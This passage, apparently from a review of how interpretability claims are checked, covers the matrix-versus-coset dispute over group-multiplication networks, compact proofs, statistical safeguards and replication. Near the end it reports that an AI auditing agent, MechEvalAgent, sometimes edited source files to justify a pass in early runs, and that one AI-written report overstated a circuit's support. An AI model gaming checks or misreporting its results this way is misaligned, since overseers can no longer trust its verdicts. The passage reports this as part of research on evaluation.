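Disputes about sparse autoencoder features are hard to settle because nobody can examine a whole language model. The networks in this section have only 128 hidden neurons, and researchers can test them on all 14,400 possible inputs. Two teams still published different explanations of how these networks work, each backed by experiments. Much of the evidence turned out to fit both explanations, and a third team argued that neither was complete.

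### Multiplying shuffles

There are six ways to shuffle a row of three objects, A, B and C. You can leave them alone (Stay), swap the objects in two positions (12, 23 or 13), move everything one place right with the last object going to the front (Right), or move everything one place left with the first object going to the end (Left). Doing one shuffle and then another always gives the same result as one of these six. For example, 12 followed by 23 turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, which is the same as Left.

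| First shuffle | then Stay | then 12 | then 23 | then 13 | then Right | then Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 12 | 23 | 13 | Right | Left |
| 12 | 12 | Stay | Left | Right | 13 | 23 |
| 23 | 23 | Right | Stay | Left | 12 | 13 |
| 13 | 13 | Left | Right | Stay | 23 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 23 | 13 | 12 | Left | Stay |
| Left | Left | 13 | 12 | 23 | Stay | Right |

Mathematicians call such a collection a *group*. Any two elements combine to give an element of the group, one element changes nothing when combined with any other, and every element can be undone by an element of the group. When three or more elements are combined, the way they are bracketed doesn't affect the result. The combination of two elements is their *product*, and the table above is the group's multiplication table. Order can matter, since 12 then 23 gives Left but 23 then 12 gives Right.

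The networks learned the same kind of table for S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects. Given permutations *x* and *y*, a network scores every possible product *z*, and its answer is the one with the highest score:

score(*z*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*z*) · ReLU(*l*ᵢ(*x*) + *r*ᵢ(*y*)) + bias(*z*).

Each hidden neuron *i* has one number for each first permutation (*l*ᵢ), one for each second permutation (*r*ᵢ) and one for each answer (*u*ᵢ). Training used only some of the pairs. The networks memorized those pairs first and began to get the rest right much later.

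### An explanation based on matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns permutations into matrices. A *representation* ρ of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. For three objects, the simplest useful one is the *sign* representation, which assigns the number −1 to each of the three swaps and 1 to the other permutations. Another representation puts the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Right and Left are then rotations by 120 degrees and the swaps are reflections, each with a 2 × 2 matrix. Both representations are *irreducible*, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones.

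The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*xy*), the matrix of the product.
3. For each possible answer *z*, multiply ρ(*xy*) by the matrix that undoes *z*, and use the sum of the diagonal (the *trace*) as the score.

If *z* is the right answer, step 3 produces the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle representation, the right answer scores 2 and wrong answers score 0 or −1.

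Chughtai and colleagues offered four lines of evidence from a network trained on S₅. Traces from two representations, sign and a four-dimensional one called *standard*, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. The same two representations accounted for over 99% of the variance in the input weights. In the neurons tied to the standard representation, the entries of ρ(*x*), ρ(*y*) and ρ(*xy*) explained 88.0% of the variance, though ρ(*xy*) contributed only 11.3%. Ablating the ρ(*xy*) part for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while ablating the rest made no difference. Giving every answer the same probability would yield a loss of 4.79.

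They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups. But their detailed explanation of how the hidden layer could multiply matrices covered only one-dimensional representations, where each matrix is a single number.

### An explanation based on cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained networks of the same design and reached a different conclusion. Its explanation uses *subgroups*, which are smaller groups inside a group. Stay and 23 form a subgroup because both leave the first object in place, and so does any combination of them.

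Following each member of a subgroup with the same extra shuffle gives a *coset*. For the subgroup {Stay, 23}, following each member with 12 gives {12, Right}, and following each with 13 gives {13, Left}. Together with {Stay, 23} itself, these cosets sort the six shuffles by where they send the first object. Doing the extra shuffle first gives a different set of cosets, which sort the shuffles by which object ends up in first place.

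A network can use cosets to determine where each object goes. For example, let *p* be the position to which *x* sends the first object, and *q* the position from which *y* moves an object into third place. The first object ends up third exactly when *p* = *q*. One neuron can compute ReLU(*p* − *q*) and another ReLU(*q* − *p*), so both output zero when *p* = *q* and one is active otherwise. The active neuron then raises the scores of all answers that put the first object anywhere but third. With enough of these neurons, only one answer fits.

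In such a neuron, the input weights are the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. They checked each neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 subgroups of the corresponding group for six objects. Across 228 networks, over 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall, usually by a factor of more than a million, a pattern the matrix explanation doesn't predict.

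### Evidence that fits both

Stander and colleagues then re-examined the earlier evidence. In the coset explanation, an answer's score reflects how many cosets it shares with the true product. The team proved that this number correlates with the trace for the kinds of coset they observed.

With three objects, the match is exact up to a constant. If each candidate answer is scored by the number of objects that it and the true product send to the same place, the right answer gets 3 and wrong answers get 1 or 0. The corresponding traces in the triangle representation are 2, 0 and −1, each one less. Subtracting 1 from every score changes none of the network's probabilities, so a close fit between scores and traces doesn't show which of the two algorithms the network uses.

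The evidence from the weights fits both explanations, since weights that are constant on cosets can also be concentrated on a few representations. Ablation doesn't distinguish between the explanations either if the same weights are important under both.

Stander and colleagues could not find the matrices in the input weights or any matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign representation. Chughtai and colleagues had recovered the product's matrix from the hidden activations almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than it sounds. Because the output layer is linear, if the scores follow the traces, one can calculate the matrix entries from the scores, however the network produced those scores.

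### A control without cosets

Besides observing their networks, Stander and colleagues altered them in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm, and the results were as predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that had learned addition modulo 53, which works like a clock with 53 hours. (This is a different Wu from the one who defended distributed alignment search.) Because 53 is prime, that group has only trivial subgroups, so a coset algorithm is impossible and the networks served as a null model.

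| Change to the network | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' weights | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign for one input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

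Every change had the same kind of effect in both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss for addition too, although this effect had seemed especially strong evidence that neurons act as on-off switches for cosets. Wu and colleagues explain the lower loss by writing ReLU(*t*) as (*t* + |*t*|)/2. In their account of the S₅ networks, the *t* terms cancel across neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the activations and makes an already accurate network more confident.

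The control networks may share some structure with the S₅ networks, which would weaken the control. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks of this kind in terms of "approximate cosets". Even if they do share structure, the interventions can't establish the exact cosets that Stander and colleagues proposed.

### How the neurons fit together

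Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both earlier observations. In the triangle representation, every matrix moves the three corners onto one another. The standard representation of S₅ does the same with five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Call such a set of vectors *B*. The network has at least one neuron for each pair **b**, **b**′ from *B*, and together they compute

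score(*z*) = −Σ **b**ᵀρ(*z*)**b**′ · ReLU(**b**ᵀρ(*x*)**a** − **a**ᵀρ(*y*)**b**′),

where the sum runs over all pairs and **a** is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. A network usually adds up several circuits of this kind.

The weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because all permutations that move **b** to the same place give the same value. The new account adds an explanation of how the neurons work together. With three objects and corners at distance 1 from the centre, every active neuron adds half its activation to the score of the right answer. For any wrong answer, at least one active neuron subtracts its full activation instead, so the right answer always scores highest and the network does not need to multiply two matrices.

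This account also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues because the two seemed equally complex. The smallest set *B* has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

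To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. One can always prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input. A correct explanation should make a proof possible with less computation, but one must assume that anything the explanation leaves out harms accuracy as much as possible. A good explanation therefore gives a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy for the same effort, or both.

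Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. A proof that splits the network into separate pathways has far fewer cases to check. It guarantees 95.3% accuracy with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. Proofs that use the whole explanation (the network attends to larger numbers and copies them) need only about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees just 70.2%, because the explanation isn't exact enough to give a tight bound.

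For the S₅ networks, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats the runner-up.
3. For each pair of inputs, calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must get all of them right.

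If the margin is 10 and the scores can be off by at most 7, the answer is certain to be right. If they can be off by as much as 12, the answer may still be right, but it doesn't count toward the guarantee. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

The shortcut comes from symmetry. In the idealized network, the score depends only on how *z* differs from the true product, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and can be computed from just one. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time needed to find the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

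Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and all had almost perfect accuracy. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, but the average guarantee was 50.4% because it was zero for about half the networks. The researchers inspected the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit their account. In some, the vector **a** differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, neurons for some of the pairs were missing. The 55 networks that did fit had an average guarantee of 91.7%. For two other groups, 48% and 78% of networks did not fit.

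All the networks examined had both properties that the earlier teams had reported. Someone who checked only for those properties would have concluded that the explanation held for every network, but the proof showed that it was incomplete for about half of the S₅ networks.

A proof based on cosets alone could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal description into a proof and may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, so this result doesn't refute the coset account. But the description is incomplete. It specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum should be otherwise, and many networks that fit it would perform badly. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it treats the hidden layer's calculation as a black box.

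The claim that these networks multiply matrices is therefore unsupported, and the coset account describes the neurons correctly but not the complete algorithm. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later supported part of the new account in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with its input and output weights aligned much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof covers networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on the whole multiplication table. For groups like S₅, where the order of multiplication matters, it describes single neurons but not how they combine.

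### Larger models

Testing a rival explanation requires no special mathematics. Ma and colleagues, for example, tested one for "reasoning features" in language models. It is hard to think of the right rival explanation, though, particularly when several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, but proofs are much harder to scale because worst-case errors build up from layer to layer. If each layer can double the error it receives and add 1 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 1,023, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a single-layer network. When they approximated three of its weight matrices separately, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

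*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applied the method to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. To avoid writing each proof by hand, it starts from a *crosscoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. For each neuron, the proof keeps only the feature that contributes most and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature supplies only about 30% of the total contribution. Penalizing the other features during training raised its share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model, and the paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

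## Which safeguards have caught errors and which have hardly been tried

Proofs are still impractical for large models, so researchers need other safeguards to test claims about them. The nine cases give some idea of how well these safeguards work. In the table, the years from claim to check are differences between calendar years. For Guided Backprop, the count starts in 2014, when the method came out.

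| Claim | Check | Outcome | Who ran the check | Years | Did anyone later fault the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop shows why a network chose a class | Random weights; maps for two different classes | Overturned | Adebayo and colleagues; Nie and colleagues | 4 | Random weights: yes. Class comparison: no |
| Three common saliency methods pick pixels worse than chance does | Squared scores; less visible filling; a random rectangle | Narrowed | Hooker and colleagues; Rong and colleagues; Song and colleagues | 0, 4, 8 | The filling: yes |
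| ELMo's layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2 | Random labels | Unsupported | Hewitt and Liang | 1 | Yes |
| Tracing a fact shows which layer to edit | Comparison fact by fact | Overturned | Hase and colleagues | 1 | No |
| Induction heads work in two simple steps | Causal scrubbing | Narrowed | Redwood Research | 0 | Yes |
| A circuit of 26 heads is 87% faithful to GPT-2 | Other ablations; statistical tests | Narrowed | Miller and colleagues; Shi and colleagues | 2 | In part |
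| If patching a direction works, the model uses that direction | Removing the disconnected part; a random-weight block | Overturned | Makelov and colleagues | 0 | Disputed |
| A model computes with its SAE's features | Random transformers; partly random SAEs | Unsupported | Heap and colleagues; Korznikov and colleagues | 2, 3 | In part |
| Small networks learn group multiplication by multiplying matrices | A rival explanation; a proof | Unsupported | Stander and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | 0, 1 | Coset interventions: yes. Proof: no |

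Eight of the nine claims were first checked within two years. Most of the networks were small or public, so other teams could easily repeat the work, and they ran nearly all the checks. The main exceptions are Hooker and colleagues, who squared their own scores, and Redwood, which also tested its own explanation of the bracket checker.

Some of the original papers reported problems that later teams made the subject of whole papers. Wang and colleagues reported a set of heads whose removal made their circuit and the full model behave very differently. Bricken and colleagues reported that features from a random transformer got automated scores similar to those from the trained one.

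### A ranking by record

This ranking is based on how many claims each safeguard has changed and how well its results have held up. With only nine cases, the order is a judgement, and one more could change it.

1. Random weights changed claims about saliency maps, patched directions and SAE features, because a network that had learned nothing gave much the same result. Nobody needs to know the right answer to run this check. A pass proves little, though, since a saliency method that printed pure noise would also pass.
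2. Comparing results item by item overturned the use of tracing to choose a layer. It also showed that the indirect object circuit differs from GPT-2 on many individual sentences. Often this takes only a new analysis of existing data. The main trap is averaging percentages whose denominators are close to zero.
3. Random baselines replace the chosen pixels, directions, heads or connections with random ones. They showed that editing random heads can work as well as editing selected ones, and that BERT's use of grammatical dependencies was unproven. They mislead when the random set isn't a fair match, as with scattered pixels compared with compact holes.
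4. Changing the ablation method or the replacement value has altered results for circuits, deletion tests and causal tracing. This exposes claims that hold under only one method. It doesn't show which of two conflicting scores to believe.
5. Random labels exposed probes that could memorize their task. But selectivity and the untrained-network control ranked the same GPT-2 probes in opposite orders, and description length put ELMo's layer 1 back in front of layer 2.
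6. Rival explanations decided the dispute over group multiplication, and Ma and colleagues used the same idea against "reasoning features". The low rank reflects how seldom anyone has a good rival to test.
7. Proofs changed one case. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, which is true of nothing else on this list. A weak guarantee is harder to read, because the proof may just be clumsy.

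### False alarms

Three checks produced negative results that later work withdrew or weakened. The measurements were sound, but each check made an unfair comparison. The workshop paper on integrated gradients used the wrong baseline, ROAR compared random masks with masks that can reveal the class, and the early study of circuit-finding algorithms used reference answers meant for another kind of ablation. A negative result therefore needs its own control, ideally a case where a good method is known to pass.

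Missed errors are harder to count. Redwood recognized the one in its first bracket explanation only because of earlier plots.

### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had a standard safeguard, correction for multiple comparisons, for years before most of them used it consistently. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) showed that without this correction, an fMRI analysis could find apparent brain activity in a dead fish.

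A brain scan consists of small cubes called *voxels*. The analysis tested each voxel separately for a change in signal while a photograph was on display, and counted a change as significant if *p* was below 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. At that threshold, noise alone would produce about eight false positives on average. Neighbouring voxels also tend to have similar signals, so false positives often form clusters that look like active brain regions.

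One common correction limits the chance of even a single false positive across all the tests, and another limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. Bennett and colleagues tried both, and no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Every major software package for brain imaging included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In a later journal article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues counted how many studies from 2008 had used one. They found 193 of 260 studies (74%) in the journal *NeuroImage*, between 60% and 75% in four other journals, and 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, in which 41% reported no formal correction. Bennett and colleagues suggest that researchers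 avoided the corrections because they feared losing their results.

Many people have since cited the salmon study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a paper on how to present brain images, attributes this partly to the study's only picture of the salmon's brain, which shows the result before correction. The corrected result, with no active voxels, appears only in the text. The study discredited uncorrected analyses but gave no reason to doubt findings that survive correction.

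### A random BERT and four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake in a language model. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT with random weights. In each layer, they tested whether the directions along which the activations varied most correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did at *p* < 0.05, without correction for multiple tests. If 240 such tests were run on noise, about 12 would pass on average.

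Correction should remove those correlations. But a probe on the random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, which only a comparison with random networks can reveal.

The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the nine cases have examples of all of them:

- Estimation error, where a result depends on the random seed, the sample or uncorrected tests. A new seed could reverse the order of ELMo's two layers.
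- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Wu and colleagues' account did not fit 45 of their 100 networks.
- Non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well, as matrices and cosets did.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim, such as using causal tracing to decide where to edit.

Confidence intervals and corrections for multiple tests address estimation error, but few of the nine claims failed because of it. Most failed because the experiment measured something other than what the claim was about, or because another explanation also fit the results. Many of these errors would have remained even if better statistics had made the results more precise.

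Still, the paper's test against random networks takes little compute. With 20 random networks, the *p*-value can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Some null models don't need new networks, since a researcher can randomly rotate the activations of a trained one.

Twenty random networks are enough for one test, but not for a separate test on each of BERT's 12 layers. Dividing the 5% limit by 12 gives each layer a *p*-value limit of about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network is a single test, so 20 are enough, but it shows only that some layer of the trained network beats the random networks.

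Yes-or-no tests can also hide information. *Go Figure* discusses a project in which about 70 teams analysed the same brain scans. The teams often disagreed about which regions were significantly active, but many of their full maps were strongly correlated. In the test of BERT's sentiment probes, no layer significantly beat the random networks, yet the trained model's advantage grew clearly in the later layers. Reporting the size of the difference as well as the *p*-value keeps such patterns visible.

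### Confidence intervals

Confidence intervals are already in use, though unevenly. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which tests whether interpretability methods can correct a language model's errors on medical cases, gives 95% intervals and uses a paired test to compare interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, extends them to patching and circuit scores. If each of *n* randomly chosen tests gets a score between 0 and 1, the measured average is within

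√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

of the true average with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.043. Scores of 0.87 and 0.84 for two circuits would then have overlapping intervals, although a paired comparison on the same prompts might still separate them.

That formula assumes the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and may stop when the score is good. A simple correction for this widens the margin to about 0.095 after 1,000 tests. Asiaee also offers a method that adapts to how much the scores vary and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments. On circuits for indirect object identification, some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

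For patching, Asiaee counts any score above 1 as 1, so the intervals can't show when a circuit favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. Circuits for this task can do that, and one that did so on every prompt would get a perfect score.

An interval also applies only to the ablation method and prompts the researcher chose. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores. A narrow interval from a single pipeline would leave out most of that variance.

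### Stating the assumptions

For their May 2026 audit, Lin and Liu hand-picked ten papers, both pioneering and recent, that cover several kinds of method. None had a section on *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed cause. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four didn't state any.

Lin and Liu's coding is open to challenge. They record no falsification test for Wang and colleagues, although that team's search for the worst set of heads was such a test, and their circuit failed it. Lin and Liu also say that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer.

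A follow-up in which two coders reviewed 30 papers again found no such section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the body of a paper contained one. Their agreement on how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers seldom write down their assumptions, but there is a case for doing so regardless of these counts, because testing assumptions has exposed problems. Researchers who use patching assume that the patch won't activate a dormant pathway, and Makelov and colleagues found a direction for which that was false. SAE researchers often assume that a model has one true set of features, but Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.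 Stating an assumption does little good if nobody tests it, and Lin and Liu accept that a compulsory section on assumptions could become boilerplate.

### Replication and running the code

Replication is more common than people tend to think. Hewitt and Liang confirmed the earlier finding that probes do better on ELMo's layer 1. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reran Makelov and colleagues' patching experiment and got very similar accuracies. Another team repeated the coset interventions and got the same kinds of effect in networks without useful cosets. In these cases, replication mostly confirmed the measurements, and what changed was their interpretation.

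*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the group multiplication dispute as its main example of why the field needs auditing, and attributes the conflict to inconsistent methods. That seems only half right, because much of the evidence fitted both explanations, so a shared protocol that collected the same evidence would not have settled the dispute.

One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and build guidelines from them. The proposal also includes software that traces which claims depend on which assumptions, so that a refuted assumption triggers a warning. The platform has not yet been tested with users.

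Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) automated part of the work in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a project's report, runs its code and tries to reproduce the results. They applied it to 30 projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Half of the AI-produced projects replicated known results, and the other half answered open questions.

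More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. Many failures came from missing packages, mismatched array sizes or missing files, and one notebook from a human-written project wouldn't open because of an unclosed bracket. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how many interpretability findings are false. The grading was also strict, because an item failed if any one of three runs failed it. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the three would fail it 27% of the time.

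Some of the problems affected conclusions. One AI-written report claimed strong support for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In another project, knocking out the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. A third reported a main score of 0.66 without disclosing that it was computed from only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72.

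MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human judges found, plus 51 they missed. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one judge. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access. Its main strength is checking that the code does what the report describes, but an experiment can pass that check and still patch a direction that the model never uses.

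### Preregistration

Preregistering a study means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration, citing reforms in psychology and other fields. None of the nine outcomes depended on a preregistered analysis, so they offer no evidence about how well it works in interpretability. In the closest example, Redwood asked researchers behind the standard account of induction heads to guess how that account would score.

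Preregistration would be most useful where researchers have many reasonable options. Korznikov and colleagues took the three headline scores in their abstract from different random baselines. Ma and colleagues counted the best result from several ways of inserting words. A plan made in advance would have set the baseline and the insertion method. Preregistration would suit exploratory work less well, since the aim of that work is to find a hypothesis.

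### How selection shapes the record

Checks of some kind are common. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. This figure is approximate, because the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. It also includes every paper that claimed to have run a test, however weak the test was.

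They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Thirteen had relied on sanity checks, while eight hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The most common method, used by 15, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Tests with users are rarer. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of papers, and *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found them in fewer than 1% using a much broader, keyword-based search. Such tests can show whether an explanation helps people, but not whether it matches what the model computes.

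The nine cases come from a large pool of checks, most of which led to no published change. Suppose researchers check 200 claims and 20 fail. If they publish 90% of the failures and 20% of the passes, readers see 18 failures and 36 passes, so the failure rate appears to be one in three when it is really one in ten. Selecting only cases in which something changed then raises the apparent rate to 100%.

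There can also be a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which is stronger. Researchers who introduce a method have an incentive to report the checks it passes and leave out the ones it fails. Developers of saliency methods, for example, advertise passing the randomization test. Lan and colleagues note that checking other people's work brings little prestige, and that many criticisms and negative results stay in chat servers and social media threads.

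Researchers also choose which claims to check. They focus most on famous results on small public models, so there is little evidence about obscure papers or about work on models that only their developers can inspect. Critics have also had less time to check recent claims.

Some claims have survived repeated testing. *Case Studies*, part of an unsigned website that grades interpretability claims, gives its top grade to an explanation of how a small transformer learned modular addition. It rates induction heads as the best-supported mechanism in ordinary language models because results from several methods support them. Redwood's result is compatible with that rating, since a claim can be well supported in outline and still need correcting in detail.

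To measure an unbiased failure rate, someone would have to choose claims before knowing how they will fare, run the same checks on all of them and publish every result. Shi and colleagues did part of this when they ran the same three tests on six circuits and reported both passes and failures. But two of the circuits came from compiled models, where the circuit is known in advance, and the other four were already well known.
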